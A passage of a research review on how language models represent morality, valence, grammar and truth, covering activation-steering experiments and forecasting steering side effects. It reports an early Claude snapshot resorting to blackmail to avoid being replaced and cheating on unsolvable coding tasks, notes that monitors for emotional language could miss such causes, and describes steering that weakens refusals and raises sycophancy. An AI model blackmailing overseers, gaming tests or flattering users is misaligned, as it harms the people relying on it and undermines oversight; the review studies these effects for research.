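Descriptions of cruelty and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual, so a model might give low moral and grammar ratings to any improbable text. Cho and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B using perplexity, which is higher for text the model rates as less probable. The model's moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46. Perplexity correlated at −0.59 with the grammar ratings but only −0.15 with the moral ratings. Together, these figures imply that the two ratings correlate at about 0.47 after controlling for perplexity. The researchers also wrote new sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, and the two ratings still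 correlated at 0.40.

Missing knowledge of prices may explain part of the effect on price ratings. OLMo's ratings barely followed actual prices, and it may have relied on the tone of the sentence instead. But GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 were also poor at pricing, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.41, and their price ratings were unrelated to morality. The prompt's wording, "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", may also have contributed, because a weak model could interpret it as a request to judge the whole sentence.

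Some of the contrast between models that are good at pricing and models that are bad at it follows from how correlations work. Price and morality are uncorrelated in these sentences, so the squares of the last two correlations in each row of the table can't add up to more than 1. If a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with price, their correlation with morality can be at most 0.34.

None of these checks separates morality from pleasantness, so the property that distorts the other ratings could be valence.

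### Overlap inside the models

Cho and colleagues looked for the same pattern in activations by computing a difference-of-means direction for each kind of value. They computed the grammar direction from sentences such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". These sentences have no moral content, so any moral signal in that direction is unlikely to come from an unbalanced training set.

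In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the test sentences' scores on the moral and grammar directions peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. At that layer, the morality of the act described explained more of the variation in the grammar scores than the sentence's grammar did. The moral scores did not depend significantly on grammar.

A small overlap between the two directions is enough to produce such a lopsided result. Suppose their cosine is 0.2, and the sentences vary independently in grammar and morality, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The grammar score then contains moral variation of 0.2 × 5 = 1, as much as its grammatical variation, so it correlates with morality at 0.71. The moral score contains grammatical variation of only 0.2, compared with moral variation of 5, so it correlates with grammar at 0.04.

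The sentences in this study describe acts ranging from heroism to mass murder, while many of the grammatical errors are as small as a missing plural. The asymmetry may therefore reflect the choice of sentences rather than a special status for morality. Sentences that combine mild moral differences with severely garbled grammar would test this.

The overlap between morality and price changed sign between layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, moral and price scores correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 at layer 17, and Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B showed similar reversals. All three models gave higher price ratings to objects in sentences about good acts, which is the opposite of what the angle between the directions at a single middle layer would suggest.

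The overlap also appeared in base models, so it doesn't require preference training. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many uses of "good" in ordinary text. They describe the entanglement as equal before and after further training, but their results support this only for Qwen2.5-7B, where the correlations differed by less than 0.1 in the middle layers they compared. In Mistral-Small-24B, the correlations in the base and tuned versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. A difference greater than 1 means that one correlation was positive and the other negative, so further training can change the relation substantially.

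### Reversing the moral direction

The team then intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. Ordinary ablation didn't have a reliable effect even on moral ratings, so they used *double ablation*:

h′ = h − 2(h·d)d

Here d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. This reverses the part of the activation along d instead of removing it, so a score of 3 becomes −3.

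In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the moral direction at the most effective layer raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved at some middle layers. But the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios. The other two models tested behaved similarly. Ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather showed no consistent change.

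This is good evidence of causal entanglement, because intervening on morality changed judgements of price. The control ratings were unaffected, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. A comparison with random directions would strengthen the evidence. The 0.55 figure is the best result across layers, so a typical layer would show a smaller gain.

Surprisingly, reversing d makes the price ratings more accurate. If morality influenced the ratings only through d, reversing it would turn an upward bias for good acts into an equally large downward bias, and accuracy would not improve. The improvement suggests that d carries only part of the moral influence, and that reversing it cancels some of the rest.

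### The same heads for many kinds of norm

Liga and colleagues looked for the components that produce a moral verdict and tested whether they are specific to morality. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other by a particular kind of standard. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which at least four annotators agreed with both the intended category and the intended better phrase.

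| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (quality of reasoning or evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
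| Descriptive (no one's conduct) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The experiment used seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in base and tuned forms. Each model was given a phrase followed by "is" or "is morally" to continue. Its verdict was the total probability of 14 favourable words, such as "right" and "justified", minus that of 14 unfavourable ones. Its preference on a pair of phrases was the difference between its two verdicts.

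To measure the role of one attention head, the team ran the worse version of a phrase but copied in that head's output from the better version. If e_j is the resulting change in the verdict for head j, then

share of head j = |e_j| / Σ|e_i|, summed over all heads i.

Shares are needed because raw effects are misleading. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on an early set of moral prompts than on neutral ones, mostly because every kind of effect was larger on those prompts.

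For each model, the team picked the ten heads that stood out most on the early moral prompts and tested them on the new pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. Pooled over the 14 models, the ratio of the moral share to the other share was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96). Choosing new heads on half of the new moral pairs made little difference. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio for these heads on the other half was 1.04, and heads chosen on the other norms had a ratio of 1.01 in favour of those norms.

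The models also rely on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages typically removed 23 per cent of the models' preference on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. Replacing ten random heads' outputs removed about 1 per cent. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, removing the ten heads cut the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent.

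The heads seem to contribute to judgements of good and bad in general, not only those about norms, which is close to what this report calls valence. The team added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. Their share was about a fifth smaller on pairs about things, such as harvests, but still around four times that of random heads.

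Some of the ten heads' effect may be specific to producing evaluative words. When the models had to choose between two phrases labelled A and B, these heads mattered more than every random set in only six or seven of the 14 models.

### Bad reasoning and bad conduct

The epistemic pairs are the closest these experiments come to a test of truth. The heads' share on moral pairs was 0.99 times their share on epistemic pairs with "morally" in the prompt (95 per cent interval 0.89 to 1.10) and 0.91 times without it (0.83 to 0.99). A verdict that someone was unjustified in trusting a statistic therefore depends on these heads about as much as a verdict that someone was wrong to mock a child.

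But someone can check a statistic carefully and still end up with a false belief, or trust a correct one without checking, so being justified is different from being right about the facts. The epistemic pairs also describe conduct, and careless use of evidence can harm others. The annotators gave these pairs an average moral rating of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, the highest of the four non-moral norms. The result is better evidence for a shared verdict, which is also one reading of the valence-assent axis, than for a shared representation of truth and goodness.

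It also doesn't show whether a model rates good reasoning lower when it serves immoral conduct, because each pair varies only one standard. Testing this would require phrases in which the two standards conflict, like the sentences that cross morality with grammar. "Studying weather records to pick the day for a burglary" describes sound reasoning used for a crime, and "Reading a horoscope to pick the day for a charity run" describes poor reasoning used for a good cause. If a model rated the burglar's reasoning lower than that of a charity organiser who also studied weather records, moral value would be distorting its epistemic judgements.

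### A direction for the verdict and another for the standard

Liga and colleagues also computed a verdict direction, which they call the stance direction, from pairs about non-moral norms. They subtracted the average activation for the worse versions from the average for the better versions, using activations at the last token before the answer, three quarters of the way through the layers. Adding this direction on new pairs made the verdict more favourable in all 14 models, whether the phrase concerned morality, another norm or no norm at all. The increase was 40 to 240 per cent of the model's usual preference on a pair. A direction computed only from moral pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with the one from non-moral norms.

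The models nonetheless represent which kind of standard applies. When given a few worked examples and then a prompt ending in "is a matter of", they assigned the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They sometimes confused epistemic pairs with moral ones.

This information reflects more than topic. The team wrote matched phrases that differ only in who is at risk, such as "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" and the same phrase with "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral member in 90 per cent of cases.

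The category has a small causal effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a linear approximation of the later layers to find the direction that makes moral words such as "morality" more likely. Removing this direction, or swapping it for the direction of another standard, reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the models. The preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all.

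Signals that seem moral can also come from the prompt's wording. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of features from a large learned set. They selected features that separated moral from neutral prompts, but these features responded mainly to the word "morally". A phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as a moral phrase did. Without that word, moral phrases barely activated them.

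### Directions for kinds of moral concern

Models may represent morality along several directions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They wrote or collected about 200 scenarios for each foundation and computed difference-of-means directions contrasting each foundation with the others or with breaches of social convention. They tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models.

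They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. All five directions separated the relevant posts from a comparison set in all seven base models, though some were only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs not far above 0.55. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

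In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, steering along the foundation's direction steadily changed answers to a questionnaire about that foundation. Yu and colleagues interpret their results as supporting the view that morality has several dimensions and does not reduce to harm. But steering also changed answers about political ideology and general values, so the directions are not specific to moral foundations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, published in August 2026, likewise reports a component shared by different moral concepts.

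A model could have separate directions for the moral foundations and still have a single direction for good and bad. The scenarios describe violations, so both sides of each contrast are bad. Subtracting the average for unfair acts from the average for cruel ones cancels most of the badness they share and leaves what distinguishes cruelty from unfairness.

### How verdict and standard fit together

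A simple model accounts for most of these findings. Write y for the verdict (1 for good, −1 for bad) and suppose that the activation for an item judged by standard k is

h = y(v + u_k) + c_k.

Here v is a verdict direction shared by all standards, u_k is the part of the verdict specific to standard k, and c_k represents the standard itself. Subtracting bad examples from good ones under the same standard cancels c_k and leaves 2(v + u_k). Subtracting examples of one standard from equally good examples of another removes v and leaves mainly the difference between the two standards. A researcher can therefore find one general direction or many specific ones in the same activations, depending on which examples the difference of means compares.

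The cosines of 0.72 to 0.94 then give a rough measure of how much is common. If the specific parts are equally long and perpendicular to v and to each other, the cosine between two verdict directions equals

|v|² / (|v|² + |u|²),

where |u| is the length of each specific part. The common part would account for 72 to 94 per cent of a verdict direction's squared length. Random variation between examples also lowers cosines, so the true share could be higher.

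A model organised like this must still keep irrelevant standards from affecting its judgements. When it rates the grammar of a sentence about abandoning children, it has both a moral and a grammatical assessment available and should use only the grammatical one. Qwen2.5-7B, which both research groups studied, often fails to do this. The phrase pairs in the study by Liga and colleagues would not reveal the failure, because only one standard is relevant to each pair.

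The moral direction that Cho and colleagues reversed is unlikely to be the common verdict direction v. If it were, reversing it should have turned high price ratings into low ones, but the ratings became more accurate. Cho and colleagues also took their direction from sentences that asked for no judgement, so it probably represents the moral content that feeds into a verdict, whereas Liga and colleagues took theirs from the moment just before the model gives its answer.

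### Models that keep the ratings apart

Several models showed little or no entanglement in either grammar or price ratings, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cho and colleagues describe the effect on grammar as largely confined to open models, but GPT-3.5 is closed and had one of the strongest effects, while the open GPT-OSS models had almost none. Parameter count was nearly unrelated to the size of either effect.

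A model can rate sentences accurately even if its internal directions for different kinds of goodness overlap. In Qwen3-32B, a sentence's morality had no significant effect on the model's grammar ratings, but it did affect the sentence's score along a grammar direction at layer 28. Later layers may correct the overlap, or the model may rate grammar using other information.

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models, so Cho and colleagues tested embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a single vector. In OpenAI's model, grammar scores correlated at 0.68 with human moral ratings but only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. This is weak evidence about GPT-5.4, because an embedding model has a different purpose and may have different training. The team also built the directions used for scoring from phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written", which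 also express praise or blame. OpenAI and Google could settle the question by running the same 136 sentences through their chat models and recording the activations.

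## What changes when emotion, honesty or morality is steered?

Researchers can push a model towards an emotion by steering its activations or by emotional prompting, which adds emotional words to its input. Prompting gives the model new information, so a changed answer may be a sensible response to that information. Steering doesn't change the input, so it is the better test of causal entanglement. Steering emotion changes what models choose, how often they agree with users and how harshly they judge. The evidence that it changes factual answers is much weaker.

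### Three routes to a different factual answer

Suppose a model steered towards joy accepts a false claim that it would normally reject. One explanation is that the model's joy direction overlaps with its truth direction, so steering towards joy also raises the truth score of every claim. If so, steering away from joy should make the model reject more claims, including true ones.

The model may instead have taken on a different persona or tone. A cheerful character might leave a mistake uncorrected out of politeness. In that case, a truth probe should still give the false claim a low score, and the model should still answer correctly in a plain quiz.

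Steering can also degrade the text in general, which can stop a model from correcting anyone. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) trained probes to separate emotions in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, steered the model with the probes' weights at three layers, and asked it to write one sentence. Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition each came from. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 8.45 for coherence, while those steered towards anger averaged 2.43. Only about half of the words in the anger sentences were recognisable English, and roughly 40 per cent of those were expletives.

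In the simplest version of this experiment, the steering vectors for joy and anger had equal length and opposite directions, yet coherence was 8.68 for joy and 2.47 for anger. So if anger steering lowered a model's factual accuracy, a random vector of equal length would be a weak control, because it might leave the text intact. A better control is a random vector strong enough to disrupt the model equally, which is how Sadeghi and Becker compared their directions.

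### Preferences and misconduct

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. For example, in messages from a user who reported taking Tylenol, which differed only in the dose, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose approached dangerous levels.

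The researchers then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. When they steered the model with a pleasant emotion as it read an option, it favoured that option more. This is evidence that valence affects preference, which is different from moral judgement.

In a test of misconduct, an early, unreleased snapshot of the model played an email assistant that learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the snapshot resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards desperation raised this rate, and steering towards calm lowered it. The two vectors affected cheating in the same way on programming tasks with no legitimate solution.

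Adding desperation and removing nervousness both led to more blackmail, even though both emotions are unpleasant, so valence alone doesn't explain these effects. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage.

When the model was steered towards desperation, its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical, so general degradation is unlikely to explain the cheating. For the same reason, a monitor looking for emotional language could miss the cause. These experiments measured conduct and preferences, so they don't show whether emotion changes what the model represents as true.

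### Agreement with users

Choi and Weber note that Anthropic's emotion vectors also influence sycophancy. Sun, Yan and colleagues studied sycophancy using two more general axes, valence and arousal (how calm or agitated an emotion is), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). For each of 27 emotions, they computed a vector as the difference between the model's mean activations on texts expressing that emotion and on neutral texts. They then combined these vectors' main components into the two axes that best matched the model's own ratings of the emotion words, and made the axes perpendicular.

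They steered Llama-3.1-8B along each axis at every layer and measured how often its answer to an opinion question matched the user's stated view. On political questions, steering towards negative valence reduced agreement from 78 to 47 per cent. On questions about language-processing research, agreement fell from 97 per cent to 91 with negative valence and 85 with positive. Arousal had a more regular effect. On the political questions, agreement was 61 per cent with low arousal and 84 with high. Random directions had almost no effect.

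Positive steering lowered agreement with the user by 12 points, so valence is not simply agreement with the user. This doesn't contradict the valence-assent axis, which concerns whether the model itself endorses a statement, because the user may be for or against that statement. The pattern may be irregular because good and bad news affect a model at different depths. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) copied activations from sentences about good or bad outcomes into neutral versions, one layer at a time. In three small models, bad news had its largest effect 14 to 27 per cent of the way through the layers, and good news at 53 to 66 per cent. Positive and negative steering may therefore not have equal and opposite effects.

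Some of the drop in agreement could also come from steering damaging the model's output. In tests of refusal, steering Llama towards negative valence produced abnormal text in 84 to 94 per cent of responses at a strength of 0.45, but in less than 2 per cent at strengths up to 0.20. The sycophancy figures come from a strength between these, 0.30. A model that answered two-option questions at random would agree with the user half the time, so damage alone could lower agreement from 78 per cent towards 50, but it couldn't explain why high arousal raised agreement to 84 per cent.

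Sun and colleagues suggest that steering works partly through the valence of individual words. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie lower on the valence axis than words typical of compliance, such as "sure", so steering upwards makes refusal words less likely. When the researchers held the scores of 21 such words at the values they had at the start of the response, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5 to 26 per cent, while doing the same to 21 random words changed nothing. This control is weaker than it looks, because most refusals begin with "I". Its score is therefore high at the start, and holding it there throughout the response would probably disrupt the text, whereas fixing the score of an unlikely word would not.

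The word-level mechanism could still affect judgments of truth. "Correct" is a more pleasant word than "wrong", so valence steering could change the model's answer from "wrong" to "correct" at the last step without changing how it represents the claim. Experiments on factual answers should therefore use neutral answer options, such as letters whose meanings vary.

### False premises

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, come closest to testing how emotion affects truthfulness. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards joy or anger and asked it questions that contained false information. Steering towards either emotion made the model less likely to correct the error.

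A direction shared by truth and valence can't easily explain this, because joy and anger have opposite valence and should have had opposite effects. Arousal might explain it, since both emotions are fairly high in arousal, and arousal raised agreement with users in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Steering may also have changed the model's persona, and an excited or furious character may pay less attention to details.

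To limit general degradation, the researchers kept only steering methods whose output averaged at least 4 out of 5 for fluency, as rated by GPT-4o. The filter mattered because stronger steering can look more successful while ruining the text. With one vector applied at all layers, raising the strength from 0.55 to 0.80 increased the share of responses with the intended emotion from 73 to 92 per cent, but fluency fell from 4.5 to 2.4. Methods that pass the filter can still make the text worse. One that steered only two middle layers scored 4.3 for fluency and 3.9 for coherence, compared with 5.0 and 4.7 without steering. The comparison on false premises was with the unsteered model, so slightly worse text could account for part of the effect.

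Other side effects were specific to one emotion. Steering toward joy made it easier to talk the model into answering harmful requests, as did emotional prompting. Steering toward anger made the model's language more toxic but modestly improved its protection of private information.

### Moral judgement

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that the model did worse on explicit moral judgements, both when they steered its emotions and when they used prompts. The lower score could mean that the model had become harsher, more lenient or just less reliable.

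*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that steering Qwen3 towards disgust made it condemn the acts in short moral stories more strongly, and that steering it towards anger made it assign harsher punishments. When steered towards disgust, the model still condemned more harmful acts more strongly than less harmful ones. General damage to the model would have weakened this link between harm and condemnation, so these results are better evidence that a negative emotion affects moral verdicts.

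Emotional prompting has produced larger and more detailed datasets, but it doesn't test the effect of steering. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a feeling to first-person accounts of disputed acts. In one account, the narrator felt joy or remorse while buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. Seven models rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). Across 4,678 situations, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only +0.12 and −0.24.

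They also used sets of nearly identical claims about what someone deserves, some reasonable and some not. Adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20 per cent of the sets. This happened in 3 per cent of the sets with GPT-5.1.

Valence can't explain all of these shifts, since remorse is unpleasant but raised acceptability, and relief is pleasant but lowered it. Four people who rated 100 of the situations gave slightly higher scores on average when the narrator felt any emotion, by 0.20 points for positive emotions and 0.25 for negative ones, though the raters differed widely. A remorseful narrator also regrets the act, which many people would consider morally relevant. To test whether the feeling itself matters, researchers could add a remorse direction to the model's activations while it reads the original, unemotional account.

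### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

Steering usually changes what a model writes, and that text then becomes part of the model's input. If a model steered towards joy describes a place very favourably and later prefers it, the description alone may explain the preference. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment that rules out this explanation.

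A model wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, without any steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again and steered only while it processed the passages about one zone. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, which later tokens can draw on, in what engineers call the KV cache. The steering altered this cache but not a single word. The researchers then switched it off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. They measured

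m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

and subtracted the value of m for the same text without any steering.

In OLMo-2-32B, the more positive the steering was, the more the model favoured the steered zone. Steering along 24 random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had weaker effects. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, and general damage to the model would not explain that reversal.

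The effect was clear in five of seven open models and weak or absent in the other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The valence direction's average effect across the questions about continuing and avoiding was larger than that of the strongest random direction in all seven models, though in Qwen3-32B this came entirely from the question about avoiding.

The valence seems to attach to the zone rather than to the model's own visit. In three models, steering the passages about a visitor called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as steering the passages about its own visits. This is consistent with the direction marking things as good or bad in general.

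Most of the models could still repeat an earlier passage word for word however strong the steering, but recall got worse in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B at higher strengths. Steering valence can therefore change how a model treats something without impairing its recall of the text. This null result is useful, but copying a passage is a much easier test than judging whether a claim is true.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of training. Hidden valence had little effect on the base model's choices. Most of the effect appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yet the valence direction barely changed between stages, with cosines close to 1, so here, comparing the directions alone would not have revealed the change in causal entanglement.

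### Steering truth and honesty

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested whether truthfulness and resistance to pressure depend on the same direction. They asked models questions from TruthfulQA, replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and counted how often the models abandoned a correct answer. Steering selected attention heads reduced these reversals more than steering the residual stream or the feed-forward layers did, so the steered figures in the table are for the heads.

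In Gemma-3-4B, steering along a truthfulness direction from earlier work made the answers before and after the challenge more accurate, but the model gave up correct answers as often as before. Steering away from sycophancy had the opposite pattern:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers, unsteered | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Correct first answers, steered | 54.8% | 51.2% |
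| Correct answers abandoned, unsteered | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers abandoned, steered | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Correct answers abandoned, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Llama, the random direction produced about a third of the reduction. In Gemma, judging from the figures, more than half of the improvement after the challenge came from the model correcting initially wrong answers, so the direction may do more than help the model resist pressure. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine of −0.22. This slight overlap had the expected negative sign, but it was not enough for truthfulness steering to reduce sycophancy.

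Steering for honesty can make a model much more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of honest answers from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy, so the improvement doesn't mean the model got more facts right.

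Evidence on whether honesty steering changes moral judgement is harder to find. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) evaluates honesty steering on everyday moral dilemmas and adds control questions about favourite colours and foods, whose answers should not change. These controls can show that an intervention is too broad. But the method is meant to change the answers to the dilemmas, so the evaluation isn't designed to reveal an unwanted link between honesty and moral judgement.

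Steering a model towards a different persona can reduce sycophancy without using a truth direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses ready-made vectors that point from a model's default character towards a role, and reports that they reduce sycophancy about as well as a direction computed specifically for that purpose.

### Steering morality

Liga and colleagues steered 14 models along a direction from phrases about other norms, such as etiquette, to phrases about morality. This direction represents the kind of standard, not whether an act is good. When the prompt asked which standard applied, adding the direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the prompt asked for a verdict, adding it did not single out the moral phrases and mostly made the tone more negative, probably because the moral phrases used to compute the direction were more negative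 than the others. This crosstalk between morality and sentiment may therefore come from the examples rather than from how the models represent morality.

Steering along random directions can also shift moral judgements considerably. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that steering a Qwen model along a direction that distinguishes judging by rules from judging by outcomes changed the log-odds of its moral answers by 1.72 on average, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random vectors. Without the random vectors for comparison, a reader might have attributed the whole shift to the direction's moral content.

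Models can also be steered with *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes its "evil" persona as using "deception and cruelty as tools". If a model steered towards this persona lies more, that isn't evidence that the model links immorality with falsehood, because the persona's description already includes both.

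The table lists the main effects of steering on behaviour other than its direct target. It leaves out emotional prompting.

| Steered towards | Behaviour measured | Model | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions | Preference for an activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stronger | Anthropic |
| Desperation | Blackmail | Early Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More frequent | Anthropic |
| Positive or negative valence | Agreement with the user | Llama-3.1-8B | No consistent direction | Sun and colleagues |
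| Joy or anger | Correcting false premises | Llama-3.1-8B | Less frequent | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
| Disgust | Moral condemnation | Qwen3 | Stronger | *Sparks of Rationality* |
| Positive or negative valence, during earlier text | Later choice | Seven open models | Followed valence clearly in five | Berg and Kaiser |
| Truthfulness | Abandoning correct answers | Gemma-3-4B | No change | Genadi and colleagues |
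| Moral standard | Verdicts of all kinds | 14 open models | Mostly more negative | Liga and colleagues |

None of these rows shows how moral steering affects factual answers. A test would need to separate morality from valence, and *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) offers a suitable control. It compares a moral direction with one computed from favourable but non-moral histories, both applied at the same layers and tokens with the same strength. The difference between their effects is the part specific to morality. If both directions made a model accept more false claims, the cause would more likely be valence than morality, provided both left the text equally coherent.

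## Can the side effects of steering be predicted or removed?

Researchers found most of the side effects described so far only after steering a model. Predicting them from the directions alone would take less work. The simplest hypothesis is that steering along a direction a changes behaviour B in proportion to the cosine similarity between a and B's own steering direction, b. If so, steering with a truth vector perpendicular to the morality vector would not affect moral behaviour, and subtracting the overlap would fix a truth vector that wasn't perpendicular. Current evidence supports this hypothesis for ratings of single words but not for longer responses.

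The hypothesis would be exact if a model's tendency towards B rose in proportion to b·h, where h is the activation. For vectors of length 1, steering would then change that tendency in proportion to α times the cosine between the steering vector and b. But the direction that steers a behaviour often differs from the one that detects it, and later layers transform the added vector before it affects the output.

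### A matrix of side effects

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and the detection of harmful intent. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and steered each model with the 47 to 52 directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for.

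They used 96 prompts, from coding problems to angry complaints and borderline harmful requests. They steered along each direction at five strengths and sampled four responses per prompt at each strength. Another model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry is the average slope of the measured behaviour's score against steering strength.

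Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. In a small control, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at several times the normal strength. Many of the side effects had a common source, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, which accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix.

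Cosine similarity predicted the side effects poorly. On behaviours held out from the fit, it explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in the three models. None of the refinements tested, including whitening, explained more than 23 per cent in any model. The best refinement differed between models, so choosing one requires measuring the side effects first.

### Effects that differ by direction

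Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, while steering towards the second reduces the first. Effects had opposite signs like this in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs where both behaviours significantly affected each other. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure, such as the cosine between the two directions, predicts the same effect both ways, so it must get one of the signs wrong in these pairs.

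Such pairs can arise if the direction that steers a behaviour differs from the direction that determines how strongly the model expresses it. Suppose a = (1, 0) steers behaviour A and b = (0.6, 0.8) steers behaviour B. The model expresses A in proportion to r_A·h and B in proportion to r_B·h, where h is the hidden state, r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (0.5, 1). Each vector then raises its own behaviour, since r_A·a = 1 and r_B·b = 1.1. Adding a also raises B by 0.5, but adding b lowers A by 0.2. Given the cosine of 0.6 between a and b, one would expect an increase in both cases.

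Asymmetry can't fully explain why cosine similarity fails, though, because an ideal symmetric measure could still predict the right sign for 87 to 91 per cent of the effects in these mutually coupled pairs.

Another problem is that a behaviour has no unique steering direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. Averaged over ten random vectors, behaviour changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations for every trait in both models tested. Sentiment changed by 0.10 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen. A steering vector can therefore contain a large part that does almost nothing. If two vectors each contain an inert part as long as the useful part, and the inert parts are unrelated, the cosine between the vectors is half the cosine between their useful parts.

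### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues built a better forecast by treating the steered and measured behaviours differently. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses per model, without steering, and recorded activations at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later. From these they fitted a matrix W, the *propagation map*, which predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a linear probe r_j at the later layer for each behaviour j. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

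r_j·(Wv_i).

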